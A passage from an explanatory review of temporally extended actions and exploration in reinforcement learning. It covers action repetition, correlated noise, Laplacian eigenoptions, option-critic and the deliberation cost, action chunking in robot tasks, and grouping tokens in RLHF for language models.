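| R2D2 | 16.44 | 39.55 | 0.102 |
| R2D2 with RND | 11.14 | 42.17 | 0.151 |
| R2D2 with Bootstrap | 16.62 | 37.69 | 0.096 |
| R2D2 with εz-greedy | 17.77 | 40.16 | 0.077 |
| Rainbow | 2.03 | 8.82 | 0.139 |
| Rainbow with ε-greedy | 2.26 | 9.16 | 0.143 |
| Rainbow with CTS | 1.73 | 6.67 | 0.150 |
| Rainbow with εz-greedy | 2.30 | 9.34 | 0.130 |

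RND and CTS give the agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. Bootstrap trains several value estimates and has the agent follow one for a whole episode, which also makes exploration persistent.

Repeating random actions cut R2D2's human gap by about a quarter. For Rainbow, the fairest comparison is with the version that used ordinary ε-greedy exploration. Against that version, the gap fell by about 9 per cent and the median barely changed. Because the human gap counts only games where the agent is worse than a human, it mostly reflects the games that are hard to explore. The bonus methods often did better than εz-greedy on those games but lost much more on the others.

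*β-DQN* (2025) notes the same weakness in methods designed for hard exploration problems, which often do worse than ε-greedy where exploration is easy. It also notes that εz-greedy is limited because its random choices do not depend on the state. An agent that has often walked into a particular wall is as likely to try it again as it was the first time.

### When repetition is the wrong bias

Repetition helps if an action has much the same effect everywhere, so that repeating it takes the agent somewhere new. Dabney and colleagues removed this property from DeepSea by randomly reassigning the two actions in every state. "Right" might be the first action in one state and the second in the next, so the agent had to find an arbitrary sequence. With this change, εz-greedy lost its advantage over ε-greedy. This fits the proofs by Li and colleagues that no set of macro-actions makes exploration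 easier on average when the agent is equally likely to need any sequence.

They also expected repetition to do worse than single random actions in a grid full of mines that end the episode, or in a maze that turns every few steps. A long repetition can leave the agent pushing against a wall for thousands of steps. If many actions have the same effect, choosing uniformly among all actions makes the agent drift in that direction, and repetition doesn't correct the drift.

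### Correlated noise in continuous control

Robots usually choose torques or movements from a continuous range, and their learning algorithms explore by adding noise to the chosen action. White noise is independent at each step. Pink noise is correlated across steps, so a push in one direction tends to continue for a while, and red noise is more strongly correlated. Because correlated noise only shifts the action the policy has chosen, the agent can still respond to the state at every step, which it can't do while repeating an action.

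In *Infant Spontaneous Movement Noise Improves Exploration in Deep RL*, López, Ernst and colleagues (2026) compared types of noise on 12 simulated tasks with two learning algorithms, using ten seeds for each combination. Moderately correlated noise scored better on average than white noise, while the most strongly correlated types did worst. The benefit was small. When they paired runs that shared a random seed, only one type beat white noise significantly more often than chance, in 56 per cent of pairs. That type's correlation rose gradually during training, following a pattern they had measured in videos of infants' movements.

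Random paths in a square illustrate the tradeoff. Paths generated with white noise stay near the centre, while those generated with red noise get stuck at the edges. White noise would suit a smaller space and red noise a larger one, so the best amount of persistence depends on how far the agent needs to go.

López and Cruz (2026), in *Fade to...Red?*, ran a larger test on four robot manipulation tasks, with 6,000 training runs and 49 noise schedules. When noise alone moved a robot arm for 50 steps, the gripper's greatest distance from its start averaged 24.5 cm with white noise, 47.0 cm with pink and 61.4 cm with red. How much this helped depended on the task:

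- When the arm only had to reach a position, 44 of the 48 schedules with correlated noise learned faster than white noise. The average success rate over training was 0.55 with white noise and 0.67 with pink.
- When it had to push a block, two schedules learned significantly faster and two significantly slower.
- When it had to grasp a block and place it somewhere, 15 of the 48 learned significantly more slowly.
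- When a robotic hand had to rotate a block, there was no significant difference.

No schedule reached a significantly higher success rate than white noise by the end of training. López and Cruz suggest that correlated noise can hinder grasping because it keeps the gripper open or closed for long periods. Grasping needs the gripper to open and then close at the right moment, unlike reaching, which needs one sustained movement.

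Their agents also used hindsight experience replay, which relabels a failed attempt as if the goal had been the position the agent actually reached. This lets an agent learn from episodes in which it never finds the intended goal, so better exploration may help less. Neither study included repeated actions, so they test the general value of persistence rather than εz-greedy itself.

### Why exploration overtook value propagation

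McGovern and Sutton concluded in 1998 that extended actions helped more by spreading value estimates than by improving exploration, whereas Nachum and colleagues found in 2019 that exploration mattered most. A likely reason is that the comparison agents had changed. Experience replay and multi-step returns are now common in deep reinforcement learning, and both spread information about rewards without extended actions. On a 12-step route to a goal, information about the goal needs at least 12 rounds of one-step updates to reach the start, or at least four with three-step returns. Replay lets the agent perform those rounds on stored experience.

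Nachum and colleagues tested the part of this explanation about multi-step returns. Their shadow agent got most of the benefit of temporally extended training from three-step returns. They did not test the part about replay, since all their agents used it, but they point to Jong and colleagues, who found in a gridworld that replay alone matched the gain from learned options.

The claim that these changes explain the different rankings is an inference, because neither study ran the other's tasks with its own methods. The tasks may matter as much as the algorithms. Exploration has little room to improve in a small gridworld, while in the ant tasks almost nothing happens until the robot travels some distance. A 1998 result also counts against a simple version of the explanation, because options led to the optimal policy sooner than eligibility traces did, even though traces also spread value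 estimates quickly.

### Benefits that remain without exploration

Researchers still credit hierarchy with benefits other than exploration. The 2025 survey by Klissarov and colleagues treats exploration, credit assignment (working out which earlier choices led to a reward) and transfer to new tasks as separate benefits. The most direct way to test for the last two is to remove exploration altogether.

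Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, did this with offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns only from a fixed set of recorded experience. They began with a simple chain of states. In each state, the correct action moves the agent forward and the incorrect one sends it back to the beginning. The recorded data covered the whole chain, so the agent did not need to explore.

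An agent with one-step updates did worse than one with 64-step returns, and its performance fell faster as the chain of states grew from 256 to 4,096. Each one-step update uses the estimate for the next state, including any error in it, so errors build up along the chain. On a chain of 512 states, information about the goal passes through about 500 estimates with one-step updates and about eight with 64-step returns. Larger networks and different learning rates helped little or not at all.

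Park and colleagues used four difficult simulated robot tasks, with up to a billion recorded steps for each. They distinguished the value horizon from the policy horizon. The value horizon is the number of updates that reward information must pass through, and multi-step returns shorten it. The policy horizon is the distance to the goal that a policy must take into account when it chooses an action. A hierarchical policy shortens this horizon because its higher level picks a nearby subgoal and its lower level only has to reach that subgoal.

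Multi-step returns improved results on many of the tasks. Hierarchical policies brought large improvements on a different set of tasks, even when they only imitated the recorded behaviour without learning values. Agents without a hierarchical policy struggled to succeed at all on the task with eight cubes to move. Only the methods that shortened both horizons made real progress on all four tasks, though none mastered them all.

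These results limit the conclusion of Nachum and colleagues. As they had found, multi-step returns replaced much of the benefit of temporally extended training. But hierarchical policies also made the right actions easier to learn from the same data, an effect that had been negligible in their shadow test. The tasks probably account for some of the difference, since Park and colleagues deliberately chose ones with much longer solutions.

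Multi-step returns are also limited as a substitute for options. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that an agent that learns only from fixed-length segments may be unable to distinguish an optimal policy from a worse one, even with unlimited data and a deterministic environment. For example, an objective that counts only the rewards within ten-step segments does not favor a route whose only reward comes on the twelfth step over a route with no reward.

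*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025) shows that an agent can explore well and still fail to learn. In the experiment, an agent had to visit several coloured locations in the right order and earned a reward only if it completed the whole sequence. It had first learned extended actions, such as "go to blue", from recordings of other agents. One version of the agent kept each extended action until a learned signal triggered a switch, while another chose again at every step.

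Both versions succeeded fairly often at the start of reinforcement learning, so both could find the reward. The version that kept its extended actions learned the tasks, but the other had not learned them after a million episodes. Their learning method makes the choices in successful episodes more likely. When an agent makes a new choice at every step, the method credits many more choices for a single reward, and most of them had little to do with earning it.

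## Agents that learn their own options

In most of the experiments so far, a designer supplied the options. An agent can also learn its own, but the designer must still choose the objective for learning them, which affects which behaviours become more likely. Kobayashi and colleagues' agent learned extended actions from recordings of other agents, which favours whatever those agents did. Without recordings, an agent can learn options from the layout of its environment, from the task's reward or from novelty.

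### Options from the shape of the state space

States are the nodes of a graph, with an edge between any two states that a single action connects. The Laplacian of this graph is a matrix with one row and one column per state. Each diagonal entry is a state's number of neighbours. The entry for two different states is −1 if they are neighbours and 0 otherwise.

An eigenvector of the Laplacian assigns a number to every state, and multiplying it by the Laplacian scales all the numbers by the same factor, called the eigenvalue. When the eigenvalue is small, neighbouring states have similar numbers, and the states with the highest and lowest numbers tend to be far apart in the graph.

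Machado, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation*, describe how to turn these eigenvectors into options, which they call eigenoptions:

1. Build the graph and compute the eigenvectors of its Laplacian.
2. Sort the eigenvectors by eigenvalue and drop the first, which gives every state the same number.
3. Pick an eigenvector e and reward the agent with e(s′) − e(s) for each move from s to s′, ignoring the task's own reward.
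4. Train a policy to collect as much of this reward as possible.
5. Let the option start wherever the agent can still gain, and end it where no action brings any further gain.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with −e, which produces an option in the opposite direction.

In a corridor of five cells, the smallest eigenvalue above zero is about 0.38, and its eigenvector is (−0.95, −0.59, 0, 0.59, 0.95). At the left end, which has one neighbour, the cell's value minus its neighbour's is −0.95 + 0.59 = −0.36, which is 0.38 × −0.95. An agent walking right receives rewards of 0.36, 0.59, 0.59 and 0.36 on its four steps, so it learns the option "walk to the right end". The negated eigenvector produces "walk to the left end". The next eigenvector, (−0.81, 0.31, 1, 0.31, −0.81), has an eigenvalue of 1.38 and produces "walk to the middle", and its negation produces "walk to the nearest end".

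In the four-room grid, the first pair of eigenoptions leads to opposite corners. Options from later eigenvectors are generally shorter.

### Cover time and sink states

The cover time is the expected number of steps a random walk takes to visit every state. Suppose an agent in the corridor moves left or right with equal probability and stays put when it walks into a wall. It takes 20 steps on average to visit all five cells if it starts at the left end, and 24 if it starts in the middle.

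Jinnai and colleagues designed covering options to reduce the cover time. A covering option starts in a single state, at one extreme of the first useful eigenvector, and ends at the other extreme. The agent adds the option to the graph as a new edge, recomputes the eigenvector and repeats. In the corridor, the first round joins the two ends to form a ring. This raises the smallest nonzero eigenvalue from 0.38 to 1.38, which means the graph is better connected. Each round provably lowers an upper bound on the cover time.

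The next table shows the average number of decisions an agent in the corridor needs if it starts at the left end and chooses uniformly among its available actions. Each option counts as one decision, and passing through the middle during an option does not count as reaching it.

| Available actions | To the right end | To the middle |
|---|---|---|
| Moves only | 20 | 6 |
| Moves and two covering options | 4.8 | 8 |
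| Moves and the first two eigenoptions | 3.2 | 16 |
| Moves and the first four eigenoptions | 3.9 | 3.75 |

All three sets of options make the far end easier to reach. But the first two eigenoptions make the middle much harder to reach, because half of the agent's choices in the three inner cells send it to an end. Machado and colleagues call states like these ends "sink states", and the doorways in Jong and colleagues' experiments had a similar effect. Covering options do less harm here because the agent can start them only at the ends. The second eigenvector adds an option that stops in the middle, which solves the problem there, but still no option stops in the second or fourth cell.

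### Learning the graph from experience

An agent that is still exploring doesn't have the complete graph, but it can estimate the successor representation, a table Ψ whose entry Ψ(s, j) is the expected discounted number of visits to state j after starting in s. Two cells on opposite sides of a long wall are close on a map, but their rows in this table are very different because an agent takes a long time to get from one to the other.

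After moving from s to s′, the agent updates the entry for every state j:

Ψ(s, j) ← Ψ(s, j) + α [ 1(s = j) + γΨ(s′, j) − Ψ(s, j) ]

The term 1(s = j) is 1 if s and j are the same state and 0 otherwise. The update works like ordinary value learning, with visits in place of rewards.

For a random walk with transition matrix P, the successor representation is I + γP + γ²P² + …, where I is the identity matrix. In the corridor, P equals I − L/2, where L is the Laplacian, so the successor representation and the Laplacian have the same eigenvectors. A Laplacian eigenvalue λ becomes 1/(1 − γ(1 − λ/2)) in the successor representation. With γ at 0.9, the eigenvalues 0, 0.38 and 1.38 become 10, 3.7 and 1.4. Their order reverses, so the agent looks for the largest eigenvalues instead of the smallest. The shared eigenvectors rely on the random walk being equally likely to make a move and its reverse.

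### Results with eigenoptions

Machado and colleagues tested both kinds of option in the four-room grid. They measured diffusion time, the expected number of random decisions needed to get from one state to another, over all pairs of states. Adding a few eigenoptions made the average much higher than with primitive actions alone, because some states became almost impossible to reach. Once there were enough eigenoptions, the average was lower than with the same number of covering options. But even a single covering option reduced the median, which is less sensitive to a few very long diffusion times.

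In another experiment, Q-learning agents trained on ten tasks with random start and goal cells. The agents learned values only for primitive actions and used options only when they explored, with ε at 0.05. Four eigenoptions were enough to speed up learning, and they did not slow it down in any task. Covering options did not help, probably because the agent could start each one in only one state and so rarely used it.

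The doorway options in Jong and colleagues' world were more harmful, perhaps because their agent chose them much more often. An agent with four moves and four eigenoptions that picks options only when exploring starts an option in about one of every 40 decisions. Jong's agent started one in about half of its decisions before it found the goal.

Machado and colleagues computed the options for these tests from the complete graph. They then let an agent learn options as it explored, using a method called covering eigenoptions. Each episode started in the same corner and lasted 100 steps, too few to visit every cell. After each episode, the agent updated its successor representation from all its experience and added one eigenoption, choosing the direction that led towards less-visited states. The agent picked an option in 5 per cent of its decisions.

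Over 100 runs, this agent needed 2,301 steps on average to visit every state, while a random walk needed 27,032. Its slowest run took 5,793 steps, fewer than the median random walk's 22,397. The agent also divided its time more evenly among the cells.

Covering eigenoptions make the agent more likely to travel all the way to the edge of the region it has explored. But the agent learns each option from recorded transitions, so an option can lead only to places the agent has already visited. Going further still depends on random choices. If the only way forward is an exact sequence of moves, the agent will rarely complete that sequence until it has found it by chance.

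### Approximating the Laplacian with a neural network

The Laplacian of an environment with a million states has a trillion entries, and the computation needed to find its eigenvectors grows with the cube of the number of states. In *Deep Laplacian-based Options for Temporally-Extended Exploration*, Klissarov and Machado (2023) therefore trained a neural network to approximate the eigenvectors directly from observed transitions.

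The network has d outputs, each a function of the state that approximates one eigenvector. Its training objective penalises large differences between the outputs for consecutive states, which makes each function vary smoothly. It also penalises functions that overlap, so the network cannot produce the same function d times. Different weights on the d functions put them in the right order.

The options use the same internal reward as before. Deciding when to stop is harder, because the original rule requires accurate value estimates. Klissarov and Machado replaced it with a 1 in 10 chance of stopping at each step. Options then last ten steps on average, and about 4 per cent last more than 30. An option therefore moves the agent in a consistent direction but does not reliably take it to the furthest state.

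They tested the method on images of a nine-room grid, a maze and part of the state space of a 2×2×2 Rubik's Cube. In all three environments, a random action replaced the agent's choice 15 per cent of the time. The agent first learned options, then kept them fixed and used them for some of its exploratory choices while it learned the task.

The agent performed well in all three environments when results were averaged over 30 runs, even counting the steps it spent learning options. It often outperformed established exploration methods, some of which never found a reward during training. Klissarov and Machado also compared the original covering eigenoptions with εz-greedy and a method based on visit counts, and found that the options covered environments with different layouts very effectively.

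### Options from task reward alone

An agent learns Laplacian options without using the task's reward. In *The Option-Critic Architecture*, Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016) present a method that learns options from that reward alone, without needing subgoals. The designer sets the number of options, and the agent learns their internal policies and termination functions together with its policy over options.

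To train the internal policies, the agent makes actions that lead to higher returns more likely. To train the termination functions, it compares two values each time it arrives in a state s while running option o. Q(s, o) is the expected return for continuing the option, and V(s) is the expected return for stopping and choosing again. The difference is the option's advantage:

A(s, o) = Q(s, o) − V(s)

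The update lowers the probability of stopping in a state if the advantage is positive and raises it if the advantage is negative. For example, if continuing is worth 0.70 and choosing again is worth 0.75, the advantage is −0.05 and the option becomes more likely to stop there. *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) describes the same rule as extending an option when it is worth more than switching. Bacon and colleagues point out that the rule is a gradual version of interrupting an option.

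"The Option-Critic Architecture" first tests its method in the four-room grid with the goal in the east doorway. After 1,000 episodes, the goal moved to a random place in the lower right room. On average over 350 runs, the agent with learned options recovered faster than two agents with only primitive actions. Its options were most likely to end near doorways, although nobody had specified doorways as subgoals.

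They also trained an agent with eight options on four Atari games. It beat the original deep Q-network on three of them: Asterix, Seaquest and Zaxxon. In a separate test on Seaquest, an agent with only two options learned to use one mainly for going up and the other for going down.

Option-critic reinforces behaviours that have already led to reward, so it provides little help in finding a first reward. Before the agent finds any reward, if all value estimates are equal, the advantage is zero everywhere and the updates contain no information about where to go.

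The method also lets every option start in every state, which Bacon and colleagues considered perhaps its biggest remaining limitation. Klissarov and colleagues list later versions that learn where options can start, add more levels of hierarchy or favour safe policies.

### Why learned options collapse

Options trained on task reward tend to shrink until each lasts a single step. If the agent always picks the best option when it chooses again, V(s) is the value of that best option, so the advantage of the current option is never positive. The updates can therefore make the current option more likely to stop, but never less likely.

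Options trained to maximise return tend to disappear. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) attributes this to agents being able to solve any MDP optimally with primitive actions. Losing the options therefore does not reduce the attainable return, but it removes the persistent exploration they can provide, because the agent then makes a new choice at every step.

An agent may also come to rely on a single option. If one internal policy can solve the whole task, the agent gets no more reward by using several. Each option improves mainly while the agent is using it, so an option that is slightly better early on gets more training and may increase its lead. But in a simulated pinball task, Bacon and colleagues' agent used all four of its options in successful runs.

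To keep the options from getting shorter, Bacon and colleagues added 0.01 to the advantage in their Atari experiments. An option then became less likely to stop if its value was within 0.01 of the best alternative.

### The deliberation cost

Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *When Waiting is not an Option*, explained this adjustment as a penalty for making decisions. They assumed that following an option takes little computation but choosing a new one takes more, so the agent receives a penalty η, called the deliberation cost, each time it switches. The termination update then uses A(s, o) + η instead of A(s, o). If continuing is worth 0.74, choosing again is worth 0.75 and η is 0.02, the adjusted advantage is 0.74 − 0.75 + 0.02 = +0.01, and the update makes the option less likely to stop.

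If an option continues with probability κ at each step, its average discounted cost per step is (1 − γκ)η. When γ is 0.99, this average is η for an option that always stops after one step and about 0.11η for one that continues with probability 0.9.

Harb and colleagues tested the cost on four Atari games. Without it, the options' probability of stopping rose quickly to 100 per cent, so every option lasted one step. In Amidar, where the player moves along a grid of paths, an agent trained with the cost kept the same option for long stretches and switched at certain intersections.

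The effect on scores was less consistent. The table includes four of the nine cost settings tested. A "local" cost counts only the immediate switch, while a "long-term" cost also includes the expected cost of future switches. The method was adapted from A3C, an agent without options.

| Agent | Amidar | Asterix | Breakout | Hero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options, no cost | 512 | 1,950 | 395 | 2,625 |
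| Local cost, η = 0.02 | 880 | 5,400 | 430 | 20,100 |
| Local cost, η = 0.03 | 854 | 3,000 | 363 | 13,490 |
| Long-term cost, η = 0.01 | 421 | 700 | 182 | 13,835 |
| Long-term cost, η = 0.025 | 777 | 8,700 | 414 | 13,630 |
| A3C | 284 | 6,723 | 552 | 28,766 |

Adding a cost improved the score in 27 of 36 cases across nine settings and four games. Of the nine settings, the local cost with η = 0.02 scored highest in Amidar, Breakout and Hero, and the long-term cost with η = 0.025 scored highest in Asterix, but one of the other settings scored 0 in Hero. A3C scored higher than every version with options in Breakout and Hero, though this comparison is uncertain because A3C's evaluation began games from different starting positions. The results are good evidence that the cost makes options longer, but weaker evidence that longer options improve performance.

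The deliberation cost η discourages the agent from switching options when the gain would be less than η, even if switching is correct. If η is larger than every possible gain from switching, the updates always make the current option more likely to continue, and whichever option starts first can take over. The right value of η depends on the size of the rewards. Harb and colleagues found that the same value had less effect in games with higher returns.

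### Subgoals based on a few features

Many other methods give each option a subgoal and reward the agent for reaching it. *Going Beyond State-Reaching* (Bagaria, De Mello Koch and Konidaris, 2026) argues that these methods usually define subgoals too narrowly by requiring the agent to recreate an entire state.

When a robot learns to grab a cup from a cluttered table, a subgoal that includes the position of every object requires a new option whenever someone moves a plate. Ten objects with five possible positions each can be arranged in 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, ways. If each subgoal specifies the position of only one object, there are 50 possible subgoals. Each one also applies in many more situations, so the robot has more chances to practise reaching it.

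Bagaria and colleagues' agent decides which features to include by looking for the cause of novelty. It estimates novelty as roughly 1/√N, where N is the number of times it has seen similar states. A state it has seen 4 times scores 0.5, and one it has seen 100 times scores 0.1. The agent then repeats the following steps:

1. It picks an option, favouring subgoals that have led to reward or are good starting points for further exploration.
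2. It follows the option to its subgoal and explores from there, seeking both reward and novelty.
3. If the novelty of a state is more than one standard deviation above the running average, it compares that state with more familiar ones from the same episode.
4. It identifies the parts of the image that account for the difference in novelty.
5. It creates an option whose subgoal is to make those parts look the same again, and ignores the rest of the image.

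In simple images, the agent finds the relevant parts by replacing one object at a time with its appearance in a familiar state. If the novelty falls sharply, that object belongs in the subgoal. In more complex images, the agent uses DeepSHAP to estimate how much each pixel contributed to the novelty.

Bagaria and colleagues tested the agent, which received only images as input, on three tasks with rare rewards. In MiniGrid KeyCorridor, the agent has to find a key and unlock a door. In VisualTaxi, it picks up a passenger on a 10 × 10 grid and delivers them to one of eight destinations. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores many rooms, collects items and avoids enemies.

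They compared their agent with two agents without options, one using ε-greedy exploration and the other seeking novelty. A fourth agent learned options the same way theirs did, but it reached a subgoal only when the entire image matched. Over five runs per task, the agent with feature-based subgoals had the best final performance on all three tasks. The agent with whole-image subgoals outperformed the novelty-seeking agent on KeyCorridor but did worse than it on the other two.

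An agent that often fails to reach its subgoals also explores less, so it may find worse subgoals later. To remove this effect, Bagaria and colleagues gave both option-learning agents the same fixed set of novel states in Montezuma's Revenge, from which each agent built its own subgoals. Over four runs, the agent with feature-based subgoals finished with an average score of about 1,100, and the agent with whole-image subgoals scored 0.

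The whole-image agent was an especially strict version of state-reaching because it required an almost exact match of every pixel. In Montezuma's Revenge, a different score or number of remaining lives would prevent a match. A method that accepted similar images might have done better, so the experiment is clearer evidence against requiring near-exact matches than against state-reaching in general.

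The number of options in Montezuma's Revenge grew quickly at first and began to level off at around 200. Broad subgoals helped slow the growth because the agent usually discarded a new subgoal if an existing one had matched a state less than eight steps away. The median subgoal matched about 71 states, and one required only that the player be in a certain part of the screen, in any room.

These options make the agent more likely to return to events that were once new, even when the surroundings have changed. They favour events that the vision system can represent as objects, and Bagaria and colleagues acknowledge that this disadvantages other kinds of feature. Some subgoals also depend on moving enemies that the agent cannot control.

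An internal reward that ignores most of the image leaves more of the agent's behaviour unspecified. An option for reaching a room earns the same internal reward whether or not the agent uses up a key on the way. The agent may therefore reach the same subgoal by routes that have very different consequences for the rest of the task.

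## Extended actions in robots and language models

Roboticists have popularized a very simple extended action called an action chunk, a short sequence of primitive actions that a policy outputs at once and then executes without observing the state in between. It works like a macro-action, except that a neural network composes a new sequence for each state, so the designer doesn't list the available sequences in advance. In the simulated tasks below, a robot arm takes five numbers per step: three for the gripper's position, one for its rotation and one for how far it opens. A chunk of five steps is a list of 25 numbers.

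Chunks first became common in imitation learning, where a network learns to copy recorded demonstrations. Li, Zhou and Levine (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking*, note that nobody has fully explained why chunks help there. They help partly because a demonstrator's next action often depends on more than the current state. Suppose a human operator always holds the gripper still for four steps above a cube before lowering it. In that position, four of every five recorded actions are "stay". A network that copies one action at a time stays with probability 0.8 at each step, so about one time in nine it stays for ten steps or more. A network that copies five-step chunks always starts lowering the gripper within five steps, because every recorded chunk that begins in that position includes the start of the descent.

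### Q-learning over chunks

Li, Zhou and Levine's method, Q-chunking, is for an agent that first learns from recorded experience and then continues to learn by acting. The agent estimates the value of a whole chunk of h actions. Its training target is

Q(s, a₁ … aₕ) ← r₁ + γr₂ + … + γʰ⁻¹rₕ + γʰ Q(s′, a′₁ … a′ₕ)

where s′ is the state after h steps and a′₁ … a′ₕ is the chunk the agent would choose there. This is the update for an option that always lasts h steps. Like a multi-step return, it carries information about rewards back h steps at a time.

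A multi-step return updates the estimate for only the first action in a segment. If a recorded segment begins with a good move and ends with a dropped cube, the update lowers the estimate for the first move, even if the agent's current policy would not drop the cube. Q-chunking instead assigns the result to the full sequence of actions that produced it.

Li, Zhou and Levine prove that their target is free of this bias, but the proof assumes the data came from a policy that chose each whole chunk from the state at its start, whereas human operators react at every step. In the earlier example where one of two gates is open, every chunk recorded from an operator would earn the reward, while an agent that commits to the same chunk in advance earns it only half the time. The recorded data therefore overstate the chunk's value. The problem does not arise when outcomes are certain, as they usually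 are in simulated robot tasks, but it could matter on a physical robot.

The agent also needs a way to pick a chunk, since most lists of 25 numbers would only make the arm jitter. In the main version, QC, one network learns to imitate the chunks in the data. The agent draws N chunks from this network and executes the one with the highest estimated value. With N = 1, it only imitates the data. A larger N lets it depart further from the data, up to a Kullback–Leibler divergence of ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 0.19 for N = 2 and 2.5 for N = 32. A second version, QC-FQL, trains a separate policy to choose chunks with high estimated value, with a penalty for departing from the imitation network.

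Exploration therefore consists mostly of movements like those in the recordings. The agent adds its own experience to the data, so the chunks it tries can change over time, but it rarely tries one that is very different from everything it has recorded.

### Success rates with and without chunks

The main tests used 25 simulated tasks in five groups. In one group, the robot presses buttons to produce a pattern, and in another it operates a drawer, a window and two locks. In the other three, it moves two, three or four cubes to target positions. Most agents trained for a million steps on recorded data and then for another million while acting. The RLPD agents skipped the first phase and trained on the recorded data together with their own experience. The table gives final success rates as percentages.

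| Agent | Design | All 25 tasks | Three cubes | Four cubes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFN | QC with single actions | 63 | 23 | 12 |
| BFN-n | BFN with multi-step returns | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| QC | five-step chunks | 86 | 64 | 73 |
| FQL | QC-FQL with single actions | 58 | 18 | 3 |
| FQL-n | FQL with multi-step returns | 57 | 1 | 36 |
| QC-FQL | five-step chunks | 86 | 53 | 77 |
| RLPD | single actions, no imitation | 67 | 41 | 0 |
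| RLPD-AC | five-step chunks, no imitation | 61 | 11 | 7 |

The large gains came when the agent chose among chunks from a network flexible enough to capture the variety in the recordings. Simply switching from single actions to chunks lowered RLPD's average success rate, and adding an imitation penalty to a policy with a simple bell-shaped distribution of actions often gave poor results too. SUPE-GT, a hierarchical agent that learned its skills from the recordings and then kept them fixed, reached only 52 per cent.

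The timing of the gains suggests that better exploration contributed. After the first million steps, before any agent had acted, QC averaged 52 per cent and BFN 51. Their scores diverged only once the agents began collecting their own experience. QC-FQL and FQL followed the same pattern, starting from 38 and 37 per cent.

However, chunks also change how the agent learns from the experience it collects. Multi-step returns did not reproduce the benefit, but they have the bias described above, so these comparisons do not rule out faster value propagation as a cause. A single-action agent that learned from QC's experience, like the shadow agent Nachum and colleagues used, would better separate the two effects. The results still show that extended actions can make a large difference in demanding tasks, including one group of tasks with 100 million recorded steps.

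### How the arm moved

Li, Zhou and Levine looked at exploration directly by plotting the gripper's positions over the first 1,000 steps of acting in one of the three-cube tasks. BFN's gripper often paused, especially while moving down to pick up a cube, as in the example of the copied pause. QC's gripper paused less and covered a more varied set of positions.

They also recorded the gripper's position every five steps throughout training and averaged the distance between consecutive positions. QC's average was higher. They take this as evidence of more coherent movement, which they say explains why the agent learned from less experience.

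The measure is an imperfect guide to exploration. An arm that swings back and forth between two places would score highly but visit very little. Five steps is also the length of a chunk, so the measure may mainly capture smooth movement within each chunk. Later in training, an agent that has learned to move cubes will travel further because it is completing the task. This is less of a problem in the plots of the first 1,000 steps.

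### The cost of longer chunks

Longer chunks carry information about rewards back faster but give the agent fewer chances to react. Li, Zhou and Levine trained QC-FQL on the three-cube tasks with chunks of 1, 5, 10, 25 and 50 steps. Final performance improved up to 10 steps and then fell. The agent with 25-step chunks learned faster at first but finished below the agent with 10-step chunks, and the agent with 50-step chunks never succeeded.

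Performance may decline because the agent cannot react while it executes a chunk, or because the network has to produce a much longer output, 250 numbers for a 50-step chunk, and may fail to learn good values for them. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Testing an agent that produces 50-step chunks but chooses a new one every few steps would help, because it would keep the long output while restoring the ability to react.

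Li, Zhou and Levine used five-step chunks in their other experiments because these generally worked well and took less computation. They know of no way to choose the length except by tuning it for each task, and suggest that future agents should choose where each chunk ends. They also expect chunks to work badly where a robot must respond to feedback at high frequency.

### Tokens, phrases and tool calls

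When a language model generates text, its primitive action is usually one token (a word or part of a word), and its state is the text so far. An extended action could be a phrase, a reasoning step, or a complete tool call, such as a search query sent to another program.

Executing several actions without observing their results does less harm in text generation than in robotics. Each token predictably adds itself to the text, so a model that commits to five tokens at once misses no new information. But the model cannot foresee what a tool will return or how a person will reply, so the end of a tool call is a natural place for an extended action to stop.

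Treating phrases as actions is difficult because there are so many possible phrases. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁵ phrases of five tokens. Chai, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *MA-RLHF*, considered it impractical to add phrases to a model's vocabulary because the model would have to be rebuilt and retrained. Their model still wrote one token at a time, and they grouped the tokens only for training.

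### Grouping tokens in training from human feedback

Their method modifies reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the standard version, people compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict which response they prefer. The language model then writes responses, the reward model scores each one, and training adjusts the language model's probabilities to raise the scores. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting version. Because the score applies to the whole response, it is hard to tell which of perhaps hundreds of tokens raised or lowered it.

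Chai and colleagues divided each response into groups, which they call macro-actions, and treated each group as one decision. They tried several rules for where a group ends:

- after a fixed number of tokens, which worked best;
- after a number picked at random from 2, 3, 5 and 10;
- at the boundary of a grammatical phrase of at most five tokens;
- just before a token that would make the group less predictable on average.

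With groups of five, a summary of 100 tokens becomes 20 decisions. The probability of a group is the product of its tokens' probabilities:

π(group) = π(a₁) × π(a₂) × … × π(aₙ)

where each factor is the probability of a token given all the text before it. The training algorithm, PPO, stops increasing the probability of a successful action once it exceeds its old value by a set ratio. Suppose the limit is 1.2 and an update has made each of five tokens 1.1 times as likely. When PPO treats tokens separately, it can keep increasing all five. The group as a whole is already 1.1⁵, or about 1.6, times as likely, so PPO with groups stops. With groups of one token, the method reduces to the standard one, and if each response is a single group, it resembles methods that treat the whole response as one choice.

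The experiments tested models with 2 to 27 billion parameters on summarisation, dialogue, question answering and programming. Chai and colleagues report improvements of up to 30 per cent in summarisation and programming, 18 per cent in dialogue and 8 per cent in question answering. Training reached the standard method's performance 1.7 to 2 times faster. For all tasks except programming, they measured success by the reward model's scores and by comparisons that GPT-4 and people made on 50 examples per task. With 50 comparisons between equally good models, chance alone typically moves the win rate by about seven percentage points, so these comparisons can confirm only large differences.

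These measures don't cover which texts the model tried during training. Both methods start by sampling tokens from the same model in the same way, so they can explore differently only after their updates have made the models different. εz-greedy works the other way, with repeated actions that shape the experience the agent collects but not the update. The results therefore support a benefit for learning in large language models but provide no evidence about exploration.

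### Hidden modes that last for many tokens

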